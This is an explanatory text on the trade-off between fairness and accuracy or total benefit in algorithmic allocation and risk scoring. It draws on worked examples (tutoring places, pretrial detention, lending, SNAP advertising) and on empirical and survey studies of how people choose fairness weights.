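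Sakata and Fukuchi train the model to cluster its predictions near the threshold that the strictest fairness limit requires, while still rewarding accurate predictions. Relaxing the limit slightly then recovers a lot of accuracy. Suppose equal approval rates require a threshold of 0.3 for one group, where accuracy alone would put it at 0.5. If the limit loosens and the threshold rises a little, the first people to lose their approval are those just above 0.3. Refusing a person at 0.31 raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.38, whereas refusing someone at 0.49 raises it by only 0.02.

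They tested the method on two sets of face images, census records and the COMPAS data, using ten settings of the fairness limit for each trained model. They scored each method by the area its compromises covered on a graph of accuracy against the difference in approval rates. On one set of face images, their method scored 0.82, compared with 0.73 for ordinary threshold changes and 0.61 for another adjustable method. It also scored highest of the three on the other datasets, although on the census records its lead over ordinary threshold changes was smaller than the variation between runs. Methods that trained a new model for each setting did better on the COMPAS data, and one of them also did better on the second set of images. These gaps were small enough that a decision maker can hardly cite the expense of retraining as a reason to keep a weight that people reject.

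### Which point to pick

A frontier excludes any option that could be made fairer without losing benefit, or more beneficial without losing fairness. For the tutoring places, every split from 70/30 to 50/50 remains, and each is best under some weighting of graduates against equal places. Gupta and colleagues recommend no particular point on the frontier. They want the people affected to look at the available compromises before anyone designs the final rule.

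Which split is closest to the ideal, here 79.5 graduates and no difference in places, depends on the units. If the city measures the distance in graduates and places, the closest split is almost exactly 50/50. If it measures each shortfall as a share of its largest value on the frontier (2 graduates and 40 places), the closest split is about 58/42. Looking for a bend in the curve doesn't settle the choice either, because the curve steepens evenly.

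The slope of the frontier equals λ and shows how many graduates a city is willing to give up to reduce the difference between the groups by one place. At 55/45 the slope is 0.075, so a city that picks this split values reducing the difference by 13 places at about one graduate. The city has to defend that value to pupils in both groups, and it cannot do so from the frontier alone.

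## How much fairness costs in practice

If the city divides its tutoring places evenly, it adds 77.5 graduates instead of 79.5. The price of fairness expresses such a loss as a share of the greatest attainable total:

price of fairness = (greatest total − total under the fair rule) ÷ greatest total.

For the even split this is 2 ÷ 79.5, or about 2.5%.

In theory, the loss from fairness can be much larger than this. Suppose 100 people share a piece of land that each of them values at 100. Ninety of them like every part equally, while each of the other ten cares only about a different tenth of it. Giving each of those ten the tenth they want produces a total value of 1,000. Giving everyone an equal area, with the ten placed in the parts they want, produces 190, which is 81% less. Researchers can therefore learn little from theory alone about how much total benefit a bank or a court would lose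 by making its decisions fairer, so they have to measure it.

The percentage also depends on what goes into the total. If 180 pupils would graduate without tutoring and the city counts them too, the same loss of two graduates is 0.8% of the total.

### Pretrial release and public services

The best-known evidence that fairness greatly reduces total benefit concerns defendants awaiting trial. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data, to train their own model of who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then compared each fair rule with the rule that prevented the most violent crime. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, so the rules differed only in whom they detained.

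| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the safest rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

Requiring equal detention rates for Black and white defendants changes the outcome for about one defendant in ten. Roughly 5% of all defendants are jailed although the safest rule would release them, and the same number of riskier defendants are released. But the safest rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who committed no violent crime in the following two years, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

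Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four programmes that could not help everyone in need. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach the 10,000 pupils in the state of San Salvador most likely to drop out. The fourth programme, which was hypothetical, used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for classroom supplies, to pick out 1,000 appeals likely to fail.

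The researchers trained many models for each programme and tested them on later periods. Without correction, the models would have reached a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Johnson County, this share was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The researchers then gave each group its own threshold to satisfy equal opportunity. This changed precision, the share of selected people who really had the predicted problem, by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes.

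The losses in these two studies differ less than they appear to. Roughly half of the people the Johnson County model selected did return to jail, more than four times the base rate of 12%. Losing one percentage point from about 50% would be a relative loss of 2%, close to the tutoring city's. The measured loss in Johnson County was even smaller, averaging 0.06 points across the models in a first test. The studies also used different fairness standards, and equal opportunity often requires a smaller change than equal detention rates do. Neither study measured total benefit. Precision measures how many of the selected people were in need, but not how much the help did for them, and the Broward County figures leave out how detention affects the people detained.

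### What makes the price high or low

The loss from fairness depends partly on how far apart the groups are before anyone intervenes. In the tutoring example, the loss from an even split grows with the square of the gap in places between the groups at the best split. When tutoring turned out to help group B less, that gap grew from 40 places to 80, so an even split loses 8 graduates instead of 2, and the percentage loss rises from 2.5% to 10.6%.

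A correction may not help if the gap between groups is already small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a standard method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, on eight datasets covering subjects such as bar examinations, farm loans and health care. When the groups' rates of positive predictions started more than 20 percentage points apart, the method narrowed the difference in 9 of 14 cases. When they started less than 5 points apart, it widened the difference in 3 of 4. The five failures among the cases with large initial gaps reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on records that the model had not seen in training. Choosing thresholds well evidently takes a fair amount of data.

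Narla's design also shows how a study can overstate the accuracy lost to fairness. The method chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of the two outcomes, but Narla measured the loss in ordinary accuracy. Choosing thresholds for a different measure could cause some of this loss even without a fairness requirement.

A shortage of places can make the loss from fairness larger or smaller. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that it kept their losses small. A programme with few places selects from the top of its list, where people in need are common on both sides of the cut-off, so a small shift in each group's threshold evens out the groups' shares. They expect larger losses in programmes that reach further down the list. This is still a conjecture, and varying the number of places in Johnson County made no visible difference to precision.

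The tutoring example shows the opposite. With only 10 places, giving all of them to group A produces the greatest total, and an even split falls 9.0% short of it because even the most promising pupils in B gain only 0.8, compared with 1 for those in A. If instead the first place were worth 1 in both groups and B's gains fell off twice as fast as A's, an even split of 100 places would again lose 2.5% of the greatest total, but an even split of 10 places would lose only 0.2%. Scarcity therefore makes the loss from fairness small if the people at the top of each group's list would benefit about equally, and large if they would not.

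The choice of standard matters at least as much. For the original 100 places, the measures of fairness introduced so far give these prices:

| Standard | Places for A / B | Graduates added | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, if a gain of 0.65 qualifies | 70 / 30 | 79.5 | 0% |
| Equal opportunity, if a gain of 0.5 qualifies | 62.5 / 37.5 | 79.2 | 0.4% |
| Demographic parity | 50 / 50 | 77.5 | 2.5% |
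| Equal average gain per place | 90 / 10 | 77.5 | 2.5% |
| Max-min | 42 / 58 | 75.7 | 4.8% |

Two of these standards reduce total benefit by the same amount, although they move places in opposite directions. A small loss is therefore a weak argument for a standard, because it does not show whom the standard helps.

Decision makers often have more choice than such tables suggest, because different models can be about equally accurate, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models may each classify 85% of people correctly but misclassify different people, and one may concentrate its mistakes in a single group. Switching to the other then loses no accuracy. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai rely on work by Emily Black and colleagues, who hold that an equally good and less discriminatory model almost always exists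 and that companies should have to look for it. The tutoring city has a similar choice. Every split between about 61/39 and 79/21 comes within half a percent of the greatest total, and with ordinary data the city could hardly tell which was best.

Choosing the fairest of the accurate models may not eliminate a significant disparity. When Rodolfa and colleagues compared a wide range of models for Johnson County, every one had a significant disparity before the researchers adjusted the thresholds.

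### When the records are wrong

Since at least 2019, researchers have questioned whether a measured loss of accuracy is always a real loss. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an experiment with American mortgage applications in which a fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose by 165% for Black applicants and by 6% for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

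Accuracy here measures how often the model agreed with lenders' past decisions, because the records don't include repayments. The drop means that the constrained model disagreed with past lenders more often, and it does not show that more borrowers would default. The COMPAS experiment in the same article has a similar weakness. Demographic parity reduced accuracy by 31% for Black defendants and by less than 5% for others, but the model was predicting COMPAS's own rating of a person as high or low risk.

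Faulty records can even make a gain look like a loss. Suppose tutoring helps both groups equally, so the *b*-th place given to B adds 1 − 0.005*b* graduates. But the city's records miss some of B's graduates, perhaps because they finish at other schools, and show the earlier figure of 0.8 − 0.005*b*. The city would calculate that an even split adds 2 fewer graduates than a 70/30 split. In reality, the even split adds 2 more, 87.5 compared with 85.5.

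Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can correct for this kind of fault even if the decision maker cares only about accuracy. Suppose a bank has had 180 urban and 180 rural applicants. In each group, the best possible rule approves 90 people, of whom 60 would repay, and refuses 90, of whom 30 would repay, so it approves two thirds of the people who would repay. If two thirds of the rural repayers are missing from the records at random, the records show 20 repayers and 30 defaulters among the rural applicants whom the best rule would approve. A model trained only for accuracy will refuse all of these applicants.

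Requiring equal opportunity prevents this mistake. The best rule still approves two thirds of the rural repayers who remain in the records (20 of 30), so it meets the requirement even on the faulty data. A rule that refuses every rural applicant meets it only by refusing every urban applicant too. On the recorded data, that makes 10 fewer errors among rural applicants than the best rule does, but 30 more among urban ones. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the faulty records is therefore also the most accurate rule in reality.

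The proof depends on strong assumptions. The two groups must have the same true base rate, and the best rule must have the same error rate in both. The disadvantaged group must not be too large, or the outcomes too unpredictable. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They also find that demographic parity and equalised odds recover the best rule under narrower conditions than equal opportunity does. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and bias, provided the most accurate rule is itself fair and, in a technical sense, robust. Valdrighi and colleagues credit Michael Wick and colleagues (2019) with the related argument that the conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from biased labels.

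*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) attributes the trade-off to the details recorded about people rather than to the recorded outcomes. If a bank has less informative records for one group, perhaps because people in that group have short credit histories, it is worse at separating good risks from bad ones in that group. Equalising the groups' error rates then makes decisions less accurate for at least one group. The paper proves that for any fair rule that appears to lose accuracy in this way, there is an ideal set of data on which the same rule is both fair and as accurate as possible.

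This theorem proves less than it seems to, because if a suitable ideal dataset always exists, its existence is no evidence that real people resemble it. The paper more usefully gives conditions under which collecting more details about people makes the predictions more accurate and so reduces the conflict.

A consequential case of a wrong target is an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, recounts that the algorithm used the cost of a patient's health care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered the problem in 2019, estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those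 receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A corrected algorithm might well predict costs less accurately, but it would be better at finding the sickest patients. Measuring accuracy on costs could therefore make this improvement look like a loss.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the same reasoning to courts, because risk scores predict arrests rather than crimes. They cite survey data in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. If the police arrest one group more readily, a model that predicts arrests will overestimate how often people in that group commit crimes.

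The drug figures are not enough to judge the Broward County estimate, because the 9% increase is in arrests for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that found no higher rate of violent crime among Black people after controlling for conditions such as poverty and neighbourhood crime. That research tests whether race itself makes a difference, but how much equal detention rates would increase arrests depends on how risk is distributed without those controls. The 9% could be too high, but this evidence does not show by how much.

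Some conflicts remain even when models predict better targets. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk and found that a single threshold still led to different detention rates. For example, everyone in one group might have a 20% risk of committing a violent crime, while half of the other group has a 10% risk and half has a 30% risk. Both groups average 20%, but even if the predictions are perfectly correct, a court that detains people above 25% will detain nobody in the first group and half of the second. Hospitals face a similar choice after they stop predicting costs, because extra care does not always help the sickest patients most.

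### When decisions change people and budgets shrink

All these measurements assume a fixed population, although a loan or a refusal can change a person's prospects. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, requiring equal approval rates sometimes lowered the average credit score of the group it was meant to help. Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a lender that gives fairness little weight might regret it later.

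A bank that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default refuses an applicant with a 0.78 chance of repaying, because the loan would lose $10 on average. But if repaying would raise the applicant's chance of repaying a second loan to 0.84, that second loan would earn the bank $20 on average. The bank would make the second loan only if the first were repaid, so the prospect of it is worth 0.78 × $20, or $15.60. This is more than the $10 expected loss on the first loan, so the bank gains by accepting the applicant now.

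Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the same credit-score data as Liu and colleagues. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Repaying raised a score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and a refusal lowered it by 50. The lender gave a weight between 0 and 1 to fairness, which meant a low refusal rate for the group it refused more often. Once the scores had changed, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight was better for the lender or for fairness and worse for neither. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from a score of about 655 to about 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. If repaying raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, every weight below about 0.27 was a poor choice.

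The result depends on the standard of fairness. When fairness meant a small gap between refusal rates, the lender also turned away more white applicants, who were the large majority, and it lost least by ignoring fairness. The comparison also covers only the lender's results after the scores have changed. A real bank would also have to count its losses on the first round of loans, which could cancel the later gain.

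Budgets change too, and cuts can make the same rule look much less fair. Moon and Guha (2026) studied this in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, using data on the people in a large North American city's shelters in October 2024. They supposed that the city offers permanent housing to every family before any single adults. The rule does not mention refugees, but it favours them because they are more often in families. With homes for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get one. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone waiting for a home may notice that refugees are 26% more likely to get one.

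When homes are plentiful, single adults also get some under the rule, and the two groups' chances are closer. The ratio between their chances rises as homes become scarcer, and it is highest when only families get any. Moon and Guha compared this rule with one that reserves 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults. At the same level of scarcity, the second rule reduces the refugees' advantage from 26% to 13%.

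Moon and Guha did not estimate how much the reserved shares reduce the total benefit. If a home did twice as much good for a person in a family as for a single adult, moving 30% of the homes from families to single adults would reduce the total benefit by 15%. If single adults benefited just as much, the reserved shares would not reduce it at all, and strict priority for families would need some other justification.

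### Objections to the idea of a trade-off

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams criticise studies of the trade-off for assuming that fairness and accuracy are opposed, that researchers can measure both without regard to history, and that equality between numbers is an adequate model of fairness. They also criticise the common proposal to reduce the conflict by collecting more data about marginalised people. They argue that research can itself produce unfairness when it leaves these assumptions unexamined.

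The mortgage and hospital cases support much of this criticism. In both, accuracy was measured against records shaped by past treatment, so a graph of fairness against accuracy would have shown correcting an error as a loss of accuracy. The four public programmes also show that nobody should assume a large conflict between fairness and accuracy before measuring it.

The objection is weaker against a comparison of fairness with total benefit. The tutoring city's two aims conflict because places are scarce and pupils in the two groups gain different amounts, not because the city assumed a conflict or described the choice as a trade-off. History may well explain why pupils in B gain less, and it may give them a stronger claim to places, but it does not change how many pupils will graduate under each split.

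The warning about data applies to the remedy that Dutta and colleagues propose. A bank with poor records on rural applicants could ask them for extra documents, such as years of rent receipts, and would then make fewer mistakes about them. But rural applicants would have to give up time and privacy that the bank did not ask of anyone else, and accuracy and error rates would show only the improvement.

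## How designers and the public choose a weight

Suppose a city knows that splitting its tutoring places evenly would mean two fewer graduates. It still has to decide whether the even split is worth that loss. Measurement can't settle this, so someone has to choose how much weight to give equality relative to the number of graduates. Officials can state the weight as a number, or they can choose between outcomes and let an analyst work out which number fits their choices.

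### Rating the aims

The simplest method is direct weighting. An official gives the least important aim a score of 1 and scores every other aim by how many times more important it is. Each score is then divided by the sum of the scores to give a weight, so an official who considers graduates three times as important as equal places gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) cites research showing that people don't give consistent weights when they repeat the method. Asking how many times more important one aim is than another is also vague, because the question doesn't specify any units.

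Zhang and colleagues recommend the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. They demonstrate it on the German credit data, with a bank that earns $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $10,000 on a default. The bank has three aims: profit, similar approval rates for applicants under 26 and older applicants, and similar error rates for the two groups. The policymaker first looks at graphs of what different pairs of thresholds would achieve. The analyst then defines a unit for each aim by dividing the range of results from the profitable pairs into intervals. One unit is $100 of profit per applicant, 10 percentage points of difference in approval rates, or 0.1 on a combined measure of the difference in error rates.

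The policymaker next compares the aims two at a time, saying which unit matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose that profit and equal approval rates matter equally, and that each matters twice as much as equal error rates. The analyst arranges the answers in a matrix, with each row showing how many times more important that aim is than the aim in each column:

| | Profit | Equal approval rates | Equal error rates |
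|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal approval rates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal error rates | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying the first row by these weights and adding the results gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, three times the weight on profit. The last row gives 0.6, three times the weight on equal error rates. If multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers scales every number in the list by the same factor, the list is an eigenvector of the matrix and the factor is its eigenvalue.

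The factor is exactly 3 when the ratings of three aims are consistent, and contradictions raise it. Suppose a policymaker rates profit 9 times as important as equal approval rates and twice as important as equal error rates. To be consistent, they should rate equal error rates 4.5 times as important as equal approval rates. If they instead rate equal approval rates twice as important as equal error rates, the factor rises to about 3.56, which gives an inconsistency score of about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues ask for new ratings when the score is above 0.1.

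With the weights in the example, a computer search found thresholds that earned the bank $110 per applicant, with approval rates that differed by one percentage point. Putting as much weight on profit as the scale allows (0.82) earned $130 per applicant, with a difference of six points. Putting the same weight on equal error rates lost the bank $250 per applicant. A policymaker should see what a set of ratings leads to before adopting it.

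The units also affect the answer more than a policymaker might notice. Along the tutoring city's frontier, the number of graduates varies by 2 and the difference in places varies by 40, so halving each range gives units of 1 graduate and 20 places. An official who rates these units as equally important has chosen a λ of 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, which leads to a 60/40 split. If the analyst had also graphed the 90/10 split, which nobody wants, the difference in places would range up to 80, while the range of graduates would stay the same. The units would then be 1 graduate and 40 places, and the same rating would give a λ of 0.025 and a 65/35 split, with five fewer places for group B.

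Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested their system with users, and they expected people to have trouble understanding and comparing the fairness measures.

### Working backwards from choices

People can choose between complete outcomes instead of rating abstract aims. Zhang and colleagues suggest this method, which they say takes more questions but is probably more reliable. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose it for setting the weight λ in their model of rides to court. They regard λ as a summary of a person's preferences over outcomes, not something the person has in mind.

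In the tutoring city, an analyst could narrow λ down with three questions.

| Choice offered | Graduates | Official picks | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 or 50/50 | 79.0 or 77.5 | 60/40 | λ is below 0.075 |
| 60/40 or 70/30 | 79.0 or 79.5 | 60/40 | λ is above 0.025 |
| 65/35 or 55/45 | 79.4 or 78.4 | 55/45 | λ is above 0.05 |

In the third question, the official gives up one graduate to reduce the difference by 20 places, so each place must be worth at least 0.05 graduates to the official. The best split for this official lies between 60/40 and 55/45, and further questions could narrow this range.

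The inference assumes that the official has a constant penalty weight, λ. Someone might prefer 70/30 to 60/40, but also prefer 50/50 to 60/40. The first choice requires a λ below 0.025 and the second a λ above 0.075, so no single λ fits both. This person isn't necessarily confused, since they may think that exact equality is valuable and that getting halfway there is worth very little. Kinney hopes to collect data on how well people's judgements fit a weighted sum.

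### An advertising budget in San Diego

A study of food assistance shows how the public makes such choices. The nonprofit Code for America runs GetCalFresh, a website that helps Californians apply for SNAP, formerly called food stamps. The site recruits applicants mainly through online ads, and spends about $400 a day on Google ads in San Diego. About 23% of adults below the poverty line there mainly speak Spanish, but under Google's default settings only about 7% of the people who enrolled through the ads did.

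Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, ran English and Spanish campaigns at alternating times of day to find out why. A Spanish-language enrolment cost 1.4 times as much as an English one under one of Google's bidding methods, and 3.8 times as much under the other. With the more expensive method, the daily budget buys roughly the following. (The third row assumes, as the researchers do, that results change in proportion to spending.)

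| Budget spent on Spanish ads | English speakers enrolled | Spanish speakers enrolled | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the 23% would therefore reduce enrolments by about a fifth. If every enrolment does equal good, total benefit would also fall by about a fifth, compared with 2.5% for equal tutoring places.

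The researchers surveyed 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans about the choice, randomly assigning each to one of five versions of the survey. Two versions, with 626 respondents, used trade-offs based on the ad experiments. The other three used invented trade-offs in which Spanish enrolments cost the same as English ones or less. Every respondent compared six ways of spending the budget, in all 15 possible pairs. The researchers counted the option a respondent picked most often as their favourite, and broke ties in favour of the option with fewer Spanish speakers.

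After adjustment to match the national population, 26% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans favoured the option with the most enrolments when the cost difference was smaller, and 27% and 48% did when it was larger. Most people in both parties therefore accepted fewer enrolments in return for a larger share of Spanish speakers, but it is less clear how many fewer they would accept. Democrats chose the option near 23% more often than any other. When the choice was only between that option and the one with the most enrolments, at the larger cost difference, 58% of Republicans chose the one with the most enrolments.

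The figures barely changed between the two versions of the survey, although one Spanish speaker cost as much as three English speakers in the first and six in the second. People with a fixed λ should give up on equality more often when the relative cost doubles. Respondents seem to have looked mainly at the proportions, so their answers show that they want some adjustment but don't reliably measure how much total benefit they would give up for it.

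In the invented versions, when English speakers cost more to enrol, maximising English enrolments now reduced total enrolments. Republicans were still the group most inclined to do it, though most of them did not. Some of the apparent support for efficiency was probably a preference for English speakers.

GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget after the study, aiming for a share of Spanish speakers close to 23%.

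### Six people or one

The same respondents also answered a question about single cases, which asked whether they would rather enrol one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three or six, depending on the version). Most Democrats and most Republicans chose the English speakers in both versions.

People accepted the exchange when they were dividing a budget and refused it when they were choosing between individuals, even at nearly the same ratio. In the table above, moving the whole budget to Spanish ads loses 29 English speakers and gains 10 Spanish speakers, or about three for one. Respondents in the other version faced three for one in the single case and still chose the English speakers. Respondents in the table's version had to choose between six English speakers and one Spanish speaker in the single case, so a worse ratio could explain part of the reversal.

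The two answers can be consistent. A person can reasonably accept enrolling three English speakers instead of one Spanish speaker, because it helps more people, but reject doing so every time, because then no Spanish speakers would be enrolled. Koenecke and colleagues point out that respondents who gave each enrolment a fixed value, depending only on language, would always have favoured one of the extreme budgets, yet many favoured one in between. A penalty for distance from 23% fits these answers better, because it makes an additional Spanish speaker worth more below that share than above it. An analyst who estimated λ from single cases would have missed this change in value.

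Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found similar support for compromise in a poll of 136 people about rides to court. They described an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live further from the courthouse and their rides cost more. Respondents chose from a picture showing the possible divisions of rides and how many people each would keep out of jail. The great majority chose to keep fewer people out of jail in total so that Black clients would get more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about 50% of the rides on average, but people within each party differed widely, so the average may describe few respondents. The sample is also too small to show reliably that the parties agree.

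### Do people prefer accuracy to fairness?

A more recent study seems to show the opposite. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about AI systems that assess people for prison sentences, health insurance, mortgages and jobs. Each participant saw one scenario and one of two sets of trade-offs, so only some answered the question about bias and accuracy. In that question, the system favours brunettes, and correcting this makes it less accurate. Participants chose from four options, ranging from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that doesn't favour them but is "highly incorrect".

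| Scenario | Strong bias, otherwise correct | Moderate bias, slightly incorrect | Accuracy first (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Health insurance | 45% | 33% | 78% |
| Mortgage | 43% | 32% | 75% |
| Job | 37% | 31% | 68% |

Much of the conflict with the San Diego study comes from how the researchers counted participants. Koenecke and colleagues counted everyone who gave up any efficiency as willing to balance it with equality. Bosri and colleagues split their four options into two halves, so a participant who accepted slightly incorrect results to reduce bias counted as putting accuracy first. If we apply the San Diego method to their data, 55% to 63% of participants gave up some accuracy for less bias. The other 37% to 45% chose the most accurate option, which is within the range for participants in the San Diego study, where 26% to 48% chose the most efficient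 advertising budget.

The results still differ. The San Diego respondents often chose an option close to equal shares, whereas only 20% to 32% of Bosri and colleagues' participants chose either of the two least biased systems. Several features of the survey could explain the difference.

The researchers defined the groups by hair colour, choosing brunettes, to keep existing stereotypes out of the answers, but this also removed any history of disadvantage that a fairer system might make up for. They described the bias as favouring one group, and some participants said that favouring a group was better than marginalising one, although the effect on everyone else can be the same. Still, participants did not treat the bias as trivial. In another question, reducing the bias made it easier to find out who had a criminal record (in the job scenario) or was wealthy (in the prison scenario), and 76%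 and 63% of participants, respectively, put fairness first. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records anyway, which weakens this evidence.

The description of the unbiased system probably matters more. "Highly incorrect" is not quantified, and it suggests a much larger loss of accuracy than the one percentage point or less that Rodolfa and colleagues measured in public programmes. In the insurance scenario, the unbiased system also charged low-risk applicants too much. Non-brunettes would gain only equal treatment, and many of them would pay higher premiums. Rejecting this system is close to rejecting levelling down, and someone could reject it while strongly supporting the transfer of tutoring places to group B. Many participants also considered inaccuracy unfair, so they were choosing between two kinds of unfairness.

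The lack of a neutral answer is a less convincing explanation. After a pilot, Bosri and colleagues removed the "no preference" option to make people choose. If people without a preference had answered at random, they would have moved the results closer to an even split and made the majority for accuracy look smaller. If they had instead picked the first answer, which in the published questionnaire is the most accurate system, they could have made that majority look larger. But the San Diego survey offered no neutral answer to its paired choices either.

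Perspective could also matter. The question asked which system participants would suggest "if you were an applicant", which invites them to think about a mistake in their own case. The San Diego respondents were dividing a charity's budget among other people, and moved towards efficiency when the question was about individuals. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) asked 747 people to choose which of two individuals should receive or lose a service, such as a tuition grant or a ventilator. Answers depended heavily on the service and on the respondent's politics, but rarely on whether the question mentioned fairness. The word "fair" is therefore unlikely to explain the clash. But every question compared two individuals, so the experiment could not test whether people judge individuals and populations differently.

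Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one sample the same trade-off in each form, with real groups and numerical losses. Until then, neither survey justifies a general claim that the public prefers fairness to accuracy, or the reverse.

People's reactions to a policy also depend on how it is described. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people rated algorithms that ignore social groups as fairer than a neutral comparison. They rated "affirmative" algorithms, which give priority to historically marginalised groups, as less fair than the comparison and not significantly different from algorithms that discriminate. In the San Diego sample, only 12% of Republicans supported affirmative action in the workplace, though about half would give up some enrolments to reach more Spanish speakers. A city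 could therefore expect different reactions to the same 50/50 split depending on whether it described the split as equal places or as priority for group B.

### Judgements without calculation

People may also judge public services without weighing one aim against another. Meier, Davis and Xu (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, showed about 1,600 Americans an imaginary school district and its state's averages. They randomly varied the district's overall pass rate (75%, 80% or 85%), the pass rate of its low-income pupils (65%, 70% or 75%) and its spending per pupil. A second experiment, with about 900 people, used the pass rate of African American pupils instead of low-income pupils.

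Respondents rated a district as more equitable when its low-income pupils did better, regardless of how well pupils did overall. The gap between the two pass rates did not help explain the ratings any further. If people judge fairness this way, a fairness score based on the gap does not measure what they mean by fairness, and the priority view and max-min are closer to ordinary judgement.

Respondents were also more comfortable with sending their own child to the district when its overall and low-income pass rates were higher. A step up in the low-income rate raised comfort about two thirds as much as a step up in the overall rate. Spending did not affect comfort, and respondents seemed to have only a vague idea of what "efficiency" meant.

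Meier and colleagues found that the effect of one pass rate on respondents' ratings did not depend on the level of the other. They conclude that the public values effectiveness and equity but is unwilling to trade one for the other. The experiment doesn't establish this unwillingness, because each respondent rated a single district and never had to give anything up. Respondents who applied a constant λ would produce the same pattern, because an improvement in equity would be worth the same to them whatever the overall result. The experiment is better evidence that people judge each aim separately and intuitively. If they do, most would find a question about exchange rates unfamiliar.

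### Whose weights count

Surveys of the general public mostly collect the opinions of people who will never be subject to the decision. The pupils in groups A and B know more about what a place is worth, but they have something to gain from their answers. Officials are responsible for the budget and have interests of their own. In Zhang and colleagues' example of bail, judges may care most about preventing crime, while citizens may care most about racial bias.

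In San Diego, current and former SNAP recipients gave nearly the same answers as other respondents, as did Hispanic Spanish speakers. Answers differed much more by political party. But Koenecke and colleagues could not afford a survey in Spanish or one aimed at SNAP recipients, so they reached few of the people whom English ads miss. In the study by Bosri and colleagues, participants from minority groups were less willing than others to accept an AI assessment in prison sentencing, but the groups did not differ significantly in the other three scenarios. Decision makers should therefore check in each case whether affected people differ from the general public, rather than assume that either result applies elsewhere.

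When people give different weights, somebody has to combine them. Suppose that 45 of 100 residents want a 70/30 split, 15 want 60/40 and 40 want 50/50. If the most popular first choice wins, the city adopts 70/30, although 55 residents want more places for B. Averaging the weights is worse, because one resident can decide the result. Any λ of 0.1 or more leads to 50/50, so a resident who wants equal places can answer 100 instead of 0.1, and that single answer would raise the average above 0.1. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 0.05, and such exaggeration would not change it. It gives a 60/40 split, which would also beat either alternative in a vote if residents prefer splits closer to their own favourite.

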